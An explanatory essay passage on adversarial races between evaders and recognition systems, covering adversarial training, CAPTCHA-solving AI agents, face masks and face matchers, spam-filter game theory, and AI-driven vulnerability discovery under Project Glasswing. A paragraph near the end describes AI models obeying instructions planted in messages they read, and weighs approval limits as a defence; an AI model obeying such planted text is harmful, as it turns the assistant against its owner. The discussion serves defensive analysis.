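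That argument shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. It also depends on clean, well-curated data. Two photos from different classes are rarely almost identical, but a genuine invoice and a fake one can be, and so can a harmless app and a malicious one that both read your contacts. Some of the trade-off is probably real for spam and malware.

Developers have kept trying to reduce the loss of clean accuracy with better training methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, aims to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness in adversarial training. Larger models and more data also improve robustness somewhat. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model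 size reduced it by 13.4%. At that rate, going from the smallest training set to the largest, an 18,000-fold increase, would help about as much as making the model ten times larger.

Data quality mattered too. Some models trained on carefully chosen images, such as DINOv2, beat others trained on far larger but less selective collections. Zimmerli's attacks were random changes, blocked-out regions, altered objects, image damage and changes of style. An evader who searched for the worst possible change to each picture would probably lower accuracy further, so the results are better evidence of how models perform in rough conditions than against determined opponents.

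Improving a model's ordinary performance doesn't reliably make it robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that letting a model do more computation before it answers improved its results on clean data without necessarily improving them on attacked data. The extra computation can greatly help against attacks if the model has already learned in training to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. The paper also says that adversarial training may harm performance on other data.

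### Attacks as extra training data

Evidence that perturbation can raise accuracy also comes from adversarial training. Developers routinely add altered copies of images, such as rotated or cropped versions, so that a network doesn't simply memorise the originals. Adversarial examples are altered copies that the network is especially likely to misclassify, so training on them might be especially useful. Before 2019, researchers had found that this improved accuracy on unaltered images mainly with small datasets or when they also had unlabelled images. In studies on ImageNet with ordinary labels, it had lowered accuracy.

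Xie and colleagues suspected that a component called batch normalisation caused the losses. It rescales the values at many points in a network, using the average and spread of the current batch of images. If the values at some point average 0 for clean images and 2 for attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch averages 1, which is wrong for both.

Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate averages for the two kinds of image and shares nearly everything else in the network. For each batch of clean photos, the training program:

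1. attacks the photos, using the averages reserved for attacked images;
2. runs the clean photos through the network with the clean averages and the attacked ones with their own;
3. updates the shared parameters to reduce the total error on both.

After training, the developer throws away the averages for attacked images and uses only those for clean images. The table gives the accuracy of four networks of increasing size on ordinary ImageNet photos.

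| Network | Ordinary training | Change with adversarial training | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 points | +0.4 points |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 points | +0.6 points |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 points | +0.8 points |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 points | +0.8 points |

A newer and more accurate network, EfficientNet-B7, rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. A still larger version reached 85.5%, then a record for training on ImageNet alone, and beat a model that had also trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photos. The gain was larger on a set of 7,500 unaltered photos chosen because classifiers often mislabel them, where EfficientNet-B7 went from 37.7% to 44.7%.

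The best attack strength depended on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientNet did best when the attacks changed each pixel by at most 1 out of 255, and the largest did best with a limit of 4 or more. Earlier studies that found adversarial training lowered accuracy had allowed changes of up to 16 and used weaker networks. EfficientNet-B7 improved to 85.1% even with ordinary adversarial training and a limit of 1, so the separate averages explain only a little of its gain. The separate averages helped more with small networks and distorted pictures.

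This can be reconciled with the losses that Tsipras and colleagues found. They also saw gains when there were few training images, and Xie and colleagues saw the biggest gains in the biggest networks. In both cases the network has enough capacity to memorise its data easily, so training on hard altered copies helps. When data are plentiful for the size of the network, or the attacks are strong, the same training removes evidence that the network was using well.

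Later work has supported the accuracy gain and tried to achieve it with less computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) estimates that the original method takes about seven times as much computation as normal training, since each batch needs five attack steps and then one pass each for the clean and attacked images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists further reports of gains on clean data, including some for models that answer questions about pictures.

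So Ton-That's suggestion that altered photos could improve a recognition system isn't absurd. But in AdvProp the network's developers made the attacks, so they could produce millions of them, set their strength to suit the network and label each one correctly. Evaders choose the perturbations that reduce accuracy most, and nobody labels their photos. AdvProp also raised accuracy on ordinary photos by less than a percentage point. A company that wanted that gain would do better to perturb its own photos than to wait for people to upload cloaked ones.

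### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, or bots. Early ones showed distorted letters that people could read and software could not. The usual roles are reversed, because the website alters the picture to make software misread it and the bot's operator wants better recognition. The designers of CAPTCHAs argued in 2003 that there would be a benefit either way, because the test would keep bots out or somebody would write a program that passed it, which would be an advance in recognition.

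Programs did eventually pass CAPTCHAs. *MCA-Bench* (2025) tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, on 20 kinds of CAPTCHA found on real websites. The models were more than 96% accurate on the simple kinds, but their accuracy fell as low as 2.5% on the hardest, which required them to manipulate something on the page or reason through several steps. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites another test, OpenCaptcha-World, in which the strongest agents succeeded about 40% of the time, far less often than people.

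Those results are probably out of date, because agents have improved quickly. They are also less reassuring for websites than they look, because a bot can try again. If attempts are independent, a bot that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of getting through within five attempts. A bot that succeeds only 2.5% of the time has the same chance within 100, unless the site limits attempts.

Developers now train agents on CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaMind* used a program to generate 16,000 CAPTCHAs in eight categories, each annotated with the relevant region of the picture and the steps to the answer. *CaptchaArena* (2026) is a larger dataset of the same type, for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. Since a program generates the puzzles, each one comes with its correct answer, and developers avoid the labelling that costs malware companies so much.

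CAPTCHA designers were right that software would learn to pass, but whether CAPTCHAs caused much of the progress in recognition is harder to show. *MCA-Bench* attributes the defeat of older CAPTCHAs to deep learning, computer vision and models trained on pictures and text together. Developers built those mostly for other purposes, and the ability to read distorted letters was a by-product. Similarly, newer face matchers could recognize people in cloaked photos without having trained on any. Evaders' tricks probably speed up progress most when they show developers a weakness that also matters for other tasks. The newest CAPTCHAs may expose such weaknesses, since an agent that can drag a puzzle piece into place is better at using websites in general.

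### Face masks

The COVID-19 pandemic created a natural experiment in face recognition in 2020, when huge numbers of people covered much of their faces for reasons unrelated to the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already running a continuing test of commercial face matchers, so it could measure the effect.

For the first round, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) tested 89 matchers that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020. Each matcher compared a photo from a visa or other immigration application with a photo of a traveller at a US border to decide whether they showed the same person. The researchers drew masks onto the border photos digitally. They set each matcher to wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 100,000, then counted how often it rejected the right person.

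The best matchers rejected about 0.3% of genuine travellers with bare faces, and about 5% when a wide mask reached nearly to the eyes and hid about 70% of the face. Many matchers that did well on bare faces rejected 20% to 50% of these masked faces. NIST's announcement gave the range for masked faces as 5% to 50%.

By November, developers had submitted 65 newer matchers. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), by the same researchers, reported error rates of 2.4% to 5% on masked faces in the best cases, about what the best software had managed on unmasked faces in mid-2017. Some developers had cut their error rates by up to a factor of ten.

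The ranges reported in July ("5% to 50%") and November ("2.4% to 5%") overstate the improvement, because the July range included mediocre matchers and the November range covered only the best. The median error rate on masked faces fell by only about 25%. The lowest error rate on the largest mask was still about 5%, a few matchers from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate, and some otherwise good newer ones failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. The table shows how many times more often the median matcher rejected the right person when they wore a mask.

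| How much of the nose the mask covered | Matchers from before the pandemic | Matchers submitted later in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 6 times |
| A typical amount | 25 times | 20 times |
| Nearly up to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* says that submission was voluntary and that a matcher in the test may not be in any commercial product. NIST also didn't know which developers had trained on masked faces, so the figures show that recognition of masked faces improved within months, but not how much of the improvement came from deliberate retraining.

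*Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (2022) isolates that effect in a smaller experiment. A network trained on bare faces was 96.6% accurate on bare faces and 86.7% accurate on masked ones. Further training on masked faces raised its accuracy on them to 95.2%, a gain of 8.5 points. If that training had lowered accuracy on bare faces by one point, it would still have raised overall accuracy whenever more than about 10.5% of people wore masks, and at the height of the pandemic far more did in many places.

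When both photos showed masks, most matchers wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often as without masks at the same setting, presumably because masked faces look more alike. Matchers from Idemia and Pensees kept the rate roughly constant, so the increase was avoidable. When only the new photo showed a mask, false matches became slightly rarer.

NIST has continued the test. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, which sells face matchers, gives the results as of December 2023. The best matcher rejected the right person 0.60% of the time with a mask and 0.13% without, at a stricter setting than in 2020 that let through at most one impostor in a million. Even so, the best error rate on bare faces had more than halved since 2020, and the best rate on masked faces had fallen further, from between 2.4% and 5%. Learning to handle masks evidently hadn't stopped matchers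 from improving on ordinary faces, though they might have improved faster without it.

Masks are now a smaller problem than bad camera angles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, the best matchers in the October and November 2026 results rejected 0.14% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photos with border photos, but 3.72% when the photo came from a self-service kiosk, where people often don't face the camera. The travellers in both comparisons had bare faces and weren't trying to evade recognition.

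NIST's digital masks fitted every face neatly, unlike real masks. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that in a US government test with live volunteers, the best combination of camera and matcher identified 96% of masked people and the worst only 4%. In one system, the camera failed to capture an image in 14% of attempts with masks, compared with 6% without.

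Masks differ from an evader's tricks in more important ways. They were common, so developers could collect plenty of examples and had an obvious reason to accept a small loss of accuracy on bare faces. People also did not start covering their eyes and foreheads when matchers learned to rely on them, whereas a spammer whose padding stops working finds new words.

People also did not choose the masks to defeat the software. Travellers at a border want the match to succeed, and most looked at the camera. A mask only hides part of the face, while a cloak makes Alice's photo resemble somebody else's. Ngan and colleagues left out patterned masks, including those "advertised to thwart face recognition", the ones most like an evader's disguise. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that recognition systems can absorb a widespread, unchanging alteration within a few years without getting worse at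 ordinary faces. It is much weaker evidence about how they would perform against an opponent who watches what the software has learned and then changes the disguise.

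## Costs, incentives and where a race settles

An evader who tracks what the software has learned still has to work on the next disguise. A spammer spends hours finding new words, and a mail provider risks blocking more legitimate mail each time it tightens its filter. A race can therefore stop without either side winning. Each side stops when it would lose more than it gained by making another move, and both accept the errors that remain.

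The loan spam from the earlier example shows how this can happen. It began with odds of 180 to 1 that it was spam, and adding five office words got it through. After the filter retrained, the spammer would need 24. If a delivered message is worth the trouble of adding at most 20 words, the spammer gives up. The provider stops too, because further retraining would send more genuine invoices to the junk folder and catch hardly any extra spam.

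### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a Bayesian filter. In one version, the spammer gains 20 units whenever a spam message gets through and loses 1 for each word added to a message. The filter gains 1 for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocks.

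The spammer looks for the cheapest alteration that the filter will accept. If $W(x,z)$ is the cost of turning message $x$ into $z$, and $G$ is the gain from getting it delivered, the spammer sends

$$x'=\arg\min_{z\,:\,\text{filter accepts } z} W(x,z)\qquad\text{provided that } W(x,x')<G$$

and otherwise leaves the message alone. When every word costs the same, this just means adding the most honest-looking words first.

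The filter's best reply is to work out, for each message that looks honest, which spam the spammer would have turned into it. It adds up the probabilities of those originals:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer makes out of $x$. In the loan example, the filter is built on the assumption that the spammer will add exactly those five office words. Each appears in 10% of honest mail, so if they occur independently, all five appear together in one honest message in 100,000, while the loan spam now always contains them. The odds become 180 times 100,000, or 18 million to 1. Real office words tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower. This defence works because the spammer is predictable. A spammer who picked at random from hundreds of equally good words would be much harder to anticipate.

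Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spams before the spammer padded them and all 481 afterwards. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93, and it correctly let through the two honest messages that the ordinary filter had blocked. A spammer who always pads never sends unpadded spam, so an unpadded message that looks like spam is more likely to be honest. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the filter designed to anticipate the changes missed 164.

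When both sides kept playing, the game never settled. The filter learned to treat the spammer's added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once the words were gone from spam, the filter stopped counting them against a message, and the spammer used them again. The filter's score swung between two values. In a race like this, the average stays steady while the tactics keep changing, which may be part of why old tricks kept returning to the spam archive.

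Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simpler game, where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. But finding it requires both sides to know the probability of every possible message, and neither does.

### When the filter has to move first

A mail provider usually commits before the spammer does. It releases a filter, and spammers test messages against it until the next release. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing. (With cloaked photos the evader is the leader, which is why the company can wait.)

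When a provider must choose a spam filter before spammers adapt to it, the best choice depends on how well each filter works after they adapt. In an invented example, one filter relies on words and catches 99% of last month's spam, but spammers can easily reduce that to 40% by padding their messages. Another relies on evidence about the sending machine and catches 95%, which spammers can reduce only to 90%. A provider that tested only on last month's spam would choose the first filter, even though the second would catch more once spammers adapted.

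Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, wrote the leader's problem as

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{D\in B(w)}\;\text{cost}(w,D)$$

where $w$ is the filter's settings and $B(w)$ is the set of replies that are cheapest for the spammer given those settings. If several replies suit the spammer equally well, the filter plans for the one that hurts it most. They argue that playing a Nash strategy is safe only if the spammer plays it too, there is just one equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter. Anyone with a test account breaks the last condition.

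In one experiment, filters trained on samples of 400 messages were tested on later mail from four collections. The best version beat ordinary logistic regression, a standard method of weighting words, in 57 of 80 comparisons and lost 5, counting only statistically clear differences. It had almost no advantage on mail from a period of a few months, and its lead shrank as the training sample grew. Against a filter designed for the Nash game, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14, so planning for spammers who react to the filter made little difference. The test didn't measure how well it would do against such spammers, because those who wrote the mail had never seen any of these filters.

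When the model set a low penalty for altering messages, its simulated spammer added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18. When the penalty was high, it added and deleted fewer than one on average.

Several assumptions of these games fail outside the laboratory. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, which they called unlikely in practice. Brückner and Scheffer treated all senders as a single player who calculates well, whereas real spammers include people running ten-year-old software. Both games also fix the possible moves in advance, so they miss new tactics, such as putting the sales pitch in a picture instead of adding words.

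### What spam earned

The gain $G$ is hard to observe because spammers don't publish their accounts. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues found a way to measure it. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One copy, of an online pharmacy, recorded who reached the purchase page but took no payment details.

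Over 26 days Storm's computers sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages, and 28 people tried to buy something, about one for every 12.4 million messages. The purchases would have come to $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day, before the pharmacy programme took its share.

Sending those messages through a spam-for-hire service, at just under $80 per million, would have cost more than $25,000. That is about ten times the sales revenue, or twenty times what a spammer would keep after splitting it with the pharmacy. The campaign could be profitable only if the sender's costs were far lower, and Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves.

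With margins like that, a small improvement in filtering can decide whether a campaign is worth running. Suppose the spammer keeps half the sales, $1,366, and running the computers for this campaign costs $1,200, leaving a profit of $166. If the filters improve from catching 98% of the spam to 98.3%, 15% fewer messages reach people. Income falls to $1,161, and the campaign loses $39. Sending more mail doesn't help if each extra message costs more than it earns.

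These sums rest on 28 purchases, and chance could easily have made the number 20 or 36. The sending prices come from advertisements and anecdotes, and the $1,200 is invented. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. Still, the thin margin fits the way spam settled down. It never went away, but by the late 2000s filters were stopping most of it and users tolerated the rest as a nuisance.

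Language models may have moved the point where the race settles. A tailored message that earned $1,000 from one recipient in 100,000 would bring in an average of one cent per recipient, compared with less than a thousandth of a cent for the Storm botnet's spam. Such messages no longer cost much to write, and filters would have to stop a far larger share of them to make them unprofitable.

### Searching with the attackers' tools

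Defenders can also try to use up the supply of attacks by finding them first. The clearest case is software flaws, which attackers and defenders look for with the same tools. One such tool, called a fuzzer, generates huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs, feeds them to the software and saves any that make it crash. A programmer then checks whether the crash reveals a security flaw. If developers find the flaw first, they can repair it before an attacker uses it to break in.

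Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* says that, from a security standpoint, the only right answer to how long to fuzz is "indefinitely", but that a business has to weigh the return. It also suggests that running twelve different fuzzers for a month should find more good bugs than running one for a year, since a single fuzzer probably tests only a small part of a program.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides search harder. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows is, on average,

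$$S=A\times\frac{N-D}{N}$$

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, because the defender has found nearly everything. So rising investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Similarly, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as one along all of it, because an invader can walk round the end.

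The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. In practice, new code could keep adding flaws, so the defender would never finish. The defender would benefit if both sides tended to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimised tools might well do so. They called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but expected defenders to gain the advantage if tools let them find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

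### Project Glasswing

AI systems provided a test of this in 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at hacking up to then. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), the company limited access to a few major technology companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 partners could search their own software before attackers had anything similar. In the 100-flaw example, if defenders find 90 flaws and attackers find 10, attackers are left with one that defenders don't know about.

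Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in Firefox 148.

How much of this was due to the model is less clear. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

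Epoch AI had no tests of flaw-finding that still left room for better scores. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Glasswing alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on it when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier systems were already good at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also predicts this result for a program whose defenders have searched it almost exhaustively.

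### Finding is faster than repairing

The formula counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but someone must still check the report, write and release a fix, and get every user to install it. Techzine reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was releasing too little data to explain why.

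The figures for open-source software have improved since then, but the backlog has grown. The May numbers come from Openwall (2026), which quoted Anthropic's public dashboard, and the November numbers come directly from the dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

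Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate flaws in total, most of which no outside expert has checked, and notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

If defenders repair only a share $r$ of the flaws they find, attackers keep $A(1-rD/N)$ usable flaws. With 100 flaws, 90 found by each side and 12% of the defenders' finds repaired, attackers have about 80 usable flaws, instead of the 9 they would have if defenders repaired everything they found. If both sides search equally hard, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found $N/(2r)$. When $r$ is below one half, that is more flaws than exist, so more searching by both sides always helps attackers. The 12% understates what defenders will eventually repair, since it includes flaws reported only days earlier. An attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, but Epoch AI found the biggest gain at that step.

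Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. As attackers get better at building exploits, the weeks before users update become riskier.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the dashboard's total. It also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That inference is weak, because finding a flaw first and keeping it quiet is supposed to prevent its exploitation.

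Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it. If so, different searchers are increasingly finding the same flaws, which is the condition that Garfinkel and Dafoe said would help defenders. It would also mean that attackers with similar tools can find the flaws in the backlog. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

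Checking findings is also a bottleneck. In October Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the work of sorting real flaws from false ones depends heavily on who checked them first.

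Mozilla's experience was better partly because it controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. Companies can speed up repairs with the same kind of tool. Techzine reports a separate Anthropic product helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Defenders may therefore gain the advantage in software with a well-funded owner long before they do in a library that two volunteers maintain and thousands of products have copied.

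### Moves that change the contest

In Dalvi's terms, an evader gives up when the cost $W$ exceeds the gain $G$. When the recogniser learns the latest trick, $W$ rises until the evader finds another. Some measures raise $W$ more permanently, or reduce $G$, without improving recognition.

One defence is to check who sent a message as well as what it contains. Standards such as DKIM and SenderID let a mail server confirm that a message came from the domain it claims. At first, spammers adopted SenderID faster than legitimate senders, because they could register a new domain and truthfully prove that the mail came from it. But a filter can attach a reputation to a proven domain, and a spammer can't use a bank's. Rewording a message is also free, while replacing a domain or sending machine is not. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a public blacklist. Those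 listed only after receiving their spamming orders were typically added within an hour and a half.

Charging for mail would have gone further. Storm's pharmacy messages earned less than a thousandth of a cent each, so a fee of a thousandth of a cent per message would have made them unprofitable, and ordinary people would not have noticed it. Nobody managed to introduce such a fee, because it stops spam only if nearly every mail provider demands it, and no provider wants to be the first to turn away unpaid mail.

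For AI assistants, the more promising approach is to reduce $G$. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 messages with planted instructions and obeys one in 200. If it can send mail to anybody, five attacks succeed. If it can only write drafts, and its owner has to approve each one addressed to a new person, those five attacks must also fool the owner. This makes planting instructions less worthwhile, even though the model is no better at spotting them. Approval is less convenient, however, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Such limits also do little against an attack that only makes the assistant give its owner a false answer.

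Protection against face recognition has to restrict the company that runs it, because a company that keeps the photos can run better software on them later. Laws can impose such restrictions. An Illinois law from 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and lets people sue companies that don't. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the web or camera footage. If such a law is enforced, the people it protects don't need a cloak that will beat the software of 2035. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under the Illinois law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States, though it could still sell to police outside Illinois.
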